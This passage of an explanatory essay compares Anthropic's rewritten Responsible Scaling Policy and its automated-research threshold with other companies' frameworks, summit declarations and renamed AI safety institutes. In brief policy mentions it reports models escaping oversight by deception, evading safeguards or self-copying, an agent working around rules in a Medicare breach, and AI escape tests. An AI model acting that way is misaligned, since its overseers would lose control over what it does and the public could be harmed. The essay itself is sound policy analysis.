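| Automated research | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Log and check all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects, test alignment and publish the findings |

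The third threshold concerns the danger that the system itself will do something nobody asked for, a hazard that Ng's definition leaves out. But the policy covers hardly any of the usual subjects of responsible AI. Anthropic limits it to the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deals with other concerns in its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

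The testing now leaves more to judgement. The 2023 version relied on tests that Anthropic had specified in advance. Since 2024 the company has instead had to argue, from whatever evidence it has, that a model is far enough from a threshold. This is sensible when tests go out of date quickly. Anthropic now publishes its reasoning every three to six months in a Risk Report, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

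The largest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is to what happens when safeguards are missing. In the 2024 version, Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund call the February 2026 rewrite the most significant update so far. They explain that the old policy tied each capability level to the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

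Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must wait until its own protections are as good as theirs.

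These promises do not cover a close race against careless competitors, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic's reason is that if it stopped and others did not, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. That could well be true, but every company in a race can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop.

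The rewrite divided people who follow AI safety. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the impression that the policy was a binding promise. One critic replied in a LessWrong discussion of the post that staff had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, and called the change massive. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

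Anthropic had the right to revise the policy, so "broke" may be too strong. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would require a major sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to make one. The rewrite removed the general condition for stopping, so Hubinger's 2023 defence no longer describes the policy.

### The threshold in practice

Anthropic soon added a test for the automated-research threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, which it defines as two years' worth of improvement in one year. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years' worth would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), because the gains multiply. The doubling must also plausibly come from automation, not just from more staff or chips, and must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

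Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to private data, assessed that claim in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Nicholas Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article co-written with a bot, that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's unpublished figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

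On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that deciding early makes sense because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time benchmarks show it. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

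Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to the work in the last row of the table, but does not by itself require a pause. Even so, on 30 November Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it also delayed a training run. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary moves towards the law he wants Congress to pass.

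The policy leaves Anthropic free to take such steps, and has done so explicitly since April 2026. Defenders of the rewritten policy can therefore say that Anthropic slowed down without being required to. Critics can answer that Anthropic is also free to resume whenever it likes.

### Other companies' names and reports

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are similar policies without "responsible" in their names. Both tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, which their titles don't mention. In OpenAI's 2025 version, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and, before releasing a model that reaches one, reviews the case that it is safe.

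Google and Microsoft also publish general reports on responsible AI. The 2025 editions, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, mostly describe how each company governs, tests and monitors its products. They mention catastrophic risk, but the detailed thresholds are in separate documents, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. Microsoft's framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. In its 2025 version, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce.

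Microsoft is therefore a good counterexample to a simple version of the neglect argument. It treats catastrophic risk as part of responsible AI, and its 2025 promise to pause was broader than the one in Anthropic's current policy. But Microsoft would decide what counts as "sufficiently", and its responsible AI report contains much less information about the thresholds than about the company's ordinary product reviews.

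Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct covers the model's behaviour. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The agent in the Medicare breach would have violated that last requirement. The code covers part of what Ng's definition omits, but a rule for a model is different from a threshold for a company, which sets out what the company must do when tests show that a model is dangerous, including when the model doesn't follow its rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

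### One model under two kinds of review

Suppose a company has trained a model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and a publisher wants to use it in a study aid for biology students. A reviewer using a checklist based on use would check whether the purpose is legitimate, whether the product treats students fairly and protects their data, whether students know they are talking to an AI, and whether the terms of use forbid harm. The study aid could pass every check. The danger comes from the model's abilities, which would be the same in every other product that used it. If thieves copied the model, there would be no application to review.

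Ng could add a question about whether someone might misuse the study aid, since he wants to discourage people from using even beneficial products in harmful ways. That would be the right question, but reviewers can answer it only by testing how much the model would help a novice, which is a test of capability. It would make more sense to run this test once, before release, than to leave it to every publisher that buys access.

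Under Anthropic's policy, evaluators first test whether the model could significantly help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree. If it could, Anthropic plans to keep filters on the model, exempt only trusted users, pay outsiders to find ways around the safeguards, and protect the model from theft. The publisher could still offer its study aid with the filters in place.

Monitoring would still be necessary, because Anthropic does not guarantee that the safeguards will stop every attacker. In September 2026 the company reported that it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*).

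If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back under its 2024 policy. Under version 3.4, releasing it without the planned protections would break the company's stated commitment to maintain them. But the two promises to delay cover only models that have crossed the automated-research threshold, so they would not apply to a model that was dangerous only because of its biological knowledge. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide whether to go ahead.

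## How governments moved from "safety" to "action", "impact" and "security"

Governments have changed their vocabulary more visibly than companies have. Britain held the first international summit on AI, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain held the AI Seoul Summit six months later, France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Britain and the United States also renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. The distraction argument implies that talk of catastrophe had been keeping bias and rights off the agenda. If so, these changes should have made room for them.

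### Four declarations

Each summit produced a declaration that was not legally binding. The first was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). In Seoul, leaders issued a short declaration and ministers issued a more detailed statement. Both appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris declaration with its signatories, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) did the same for the New Delhi declaration.

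| Summit | Catastrophic harm and loss of control | Bias, rights and inclusion | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models; misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology; "unintended issues of control" | Human rights, fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and the digital divide | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 |
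| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | "Severe risks" from models that help make chemical or biological weapons or that evade human oversight | Human rights, privacy, vulnerable groups, gender and linguistic diversity; nothing on bias | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Nothing on either; general references to safety | Human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and digital divides; nothing on bias | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; China signed, the US and UK did not |
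| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing on either; a section on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | Affordable access to AI, skills and social empowerment; nothing on rights or bias | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China |

The official list of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration has 92 names. Press totals are lower because some governments joined late. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined.

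At Bletchley, governments called for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" in the first paragraph of their declaration, listed fairness and bias mitigation in the third, and warned of catastrophic harm in the fourth. The Paris and New Delhi texts don't contain the words "responsible" or "bias", so governments did not simply swap "safety" for "responsible AI".

A summit's name is also a poor guide to what governments agreed there. The Seoul summit didn't have "safety" in its title, yet ministers there wrote the most specific passage on loss of control in the series. They warned of models that might escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission. They planned to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul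 to publish rules for severe risks by the time of that summit, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

The agenda was already growing at the Seoul summit, where leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". In their declaration, they called the next meeting the AI Action Summit. Joe Biden was still president, so the name can't have been a response to Donald Trump's return to office.

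### The dispute over Paris

In Paris, governments praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and took note of the companies' promises. They published no thresholds. The only risk they specifically promised to keep addressing was AI's risk to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation.

US Vice President JD Vance's speech there was much blunter than the declaration. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and suggested that large companies asking for safety rules might be acting in their own interest. He also promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, but wanted governments to focus on the opportunity.

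The United States and Britain both refused to sign. Vance's hostility to international regulation largely explains the American refusal. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. But a year later Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less on both subjects. Either the government had changed its mind about what a declaration needed, or its stated objection was only part of its reason for refusing the earlier one.

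Some of the best-known people who worry about advanced AI thought the Paris summit had missed an opportunity. They included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio had chaired an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which came out less than two weeks before the summit. The Seoul ministers had looked forward to its publication, but the Paris declaration does not mention it.

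Another sentence about catastrophe would have made little difference, since the Bletchley sentence was not binding either. The thresholds are a better example of what the summit missed, because they would have given governments a shared basis for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release without more safeguards. But the ministers had only stated an ambition to produce them, and might have failed whatever the summit was called.

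In his article on the two labels, Andrew Ng welcomed the change of tone. Mark MacCarthy, who studies technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the marginalising of existential risk but wanted governments to keep working on bias and on dangers that come from the models themselves. His position is coherent, since a model can be dangerous without threatening human extinction. The Paris declaration omitted existential risk, as he wanted, but it also omitted the work he wanted governments to continue.

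A commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, described the same gap and found that discussion of present harms had been muted too. The text does list human rights and gender equality among questions for "global reflection", but it doesn't mention discrimination by algorithms or wrongful arrests. Governments gave more attention to energy, jobs, open models and access to AI in poorer countries.

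This result is some evidence against the distraction argument, since extinction left the agenda and bias did not take its place. But one summit isn't enough to refute the argument, and the French government had its own reasons to change the subject. President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The hope of economic growth may have displaced both concerns, a possibility each camp tends to overlook when it blames the other.

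### New Delhi and the "Trusted AI Commons"

India's summit went further in the same direction. Its declaration has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, science and the sharing of AI resources, but does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". The closest it comes to these subjects is a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages.

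That section also introduces the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. The organisers reportedly first meant to call it the "AI Safety Commons". If so, they changed the name before the final negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already uses the name "Trusted AI Commons" and is otherwise almost word for word the text that governments endorsed. The draft does not show who wanted the change or why. The word "trusted" gives contributors less reason to think that tests for dangerous capabilities belong in the collection, though such tests would be equally useful under either name.

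The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the power of large technology companies, objected that the declaration consisted of voluntary promises that suited the industry and did little to protect the public. AI Now usually takes the ethics side of the dispute, so its complaint shows that dropping catastrophic risk didn't satisfy the people who had most wanted attention to present harms.

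There is a reasonable case for India's approach. Fortune reported that many people had hoped the summit would help middle powers shape the AI era and keep the benefits from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. A government with few chips and no frontier laboratory can do little about how those companies train their models, while cheaper access and better training could help its citizens soon. But those citizens are already exposed to biased software and would also suffer from an AI-assisted pandemic, so sharing AI more widely doesn't remove the need for rules on both problems.

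New Delhi also attracted the most signatures of any summit, including those of the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran. This broad agreement is less significant because the text requires so little of its signatories. Four summits, each with a different guest list, are too few to show that governments can agree widely only when they leave out the risks. But the United States signed this text after refusing to sign the Paris one, which included more on rights, inclusion and international governance.

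### What the renamed institutes kept

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

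So the British institute dropped bias but kept catastrophic misuse. It also kept loss of control, although "security" may suggest only the threat from human attackers. Its 2025 research agenda covered the danger that advanced systems would escape human control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025*, from the British industry body techUK, also records that the institute continued to evaluate frontier models. This is a counterexample to the fear that a broader or blander label will push out catastrophic risk, though people who worry about biased software have more reason to complain.

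The American institute changed in two stages. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in Wired that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had sent new agreements to the institute's outside research partners. The agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It had also stopped encouraging work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth, and asked researchers to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

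A victory of one camp over the other does not easily explain why all three terms disappeared together. Their removal fits the fear Albergotti had reported a year earlier, that conservatives would lump "AI safety" together with "woke AI". The agreements show which words the administration disliked, but they covered only outside partners, so they are weaker evidence of what the institute's own staff went on testing.

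In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Yet the center's job included evaluating AI systems for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in other countries' models, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

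The center therefore kept the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, added competition with China, and dropped fairness. The announcement did not mention loss of control, though the White House's AI Action Plan, published the next month, called for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. "Demonstrable" is an unhelpful test for loss of control. A laboratory can measure whether a model gives useful advice about a pathogen, but the worst losses of control would involve systems more capable than any it has tested.

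### Catastrophic language returns in late 2026

King Charles met AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks, which appeared on 4 December. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the principles call on developers to address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", and require humans always to remain in control because the "stakes are ultimate".

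The same document covers much of the traditional ground of responsible AI. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, accountability for those with power over it, and wider access to education for disadvantaged young people. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the principles describe "prudence at the frontier" as common sense. The King spoke of responsible AI development. This is a clear case of people using "responsible" as a broad label that includes the danger of extinction.

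The principles commit nobody to anything specific. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) explains that they offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, and are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Staff from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, but contributing to a text commits a company to much less than promising to delay a model. The principles' wording is stronger than Bletchley's, which mentions catastrophic harm but never existential risk. But the Bletchley governments at least resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and to develop policies for them.

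A firmer agreement may follow, though so far it is the aim of only one government. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that week that AI might escape human control. ABC News reports that he hopes to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a global agreement for leaders to ratify at a summit in Manchester.

The United States and China have also returned to the subject. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*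 (2026), but Xinhua's announcement still refers to artificial intelligence.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details. China's official account had one line on the subject, calling for better communication and for AI to remain "always under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. The phrase "joint guardrails" therefore commits neither country to a particular rule.

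US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite understanding in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This would rule out one route to catastrophe if both armed forces followed it. But Bessent, speaking in a television interview, did not define "major" or explain how either country would check the other's compliance. The September agreement on an incident channel is more modest, but it gives officials on both sides something to set up and use.

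Thorbecke calls Bessent's understanding the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation, and is more encouraged by developments inside China. An analysis of 857 AI models released between 2021 and September 2026 found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of them. Since then, Tencent has released an 81-page account of its latest model that includes independent tests for frontier risks, and DeepSeek has commissioned outsiders to assess whether one of its systems could escape human control. China's government added loss of control to its AI Safety Governance Framework in September, although its officials still publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering.
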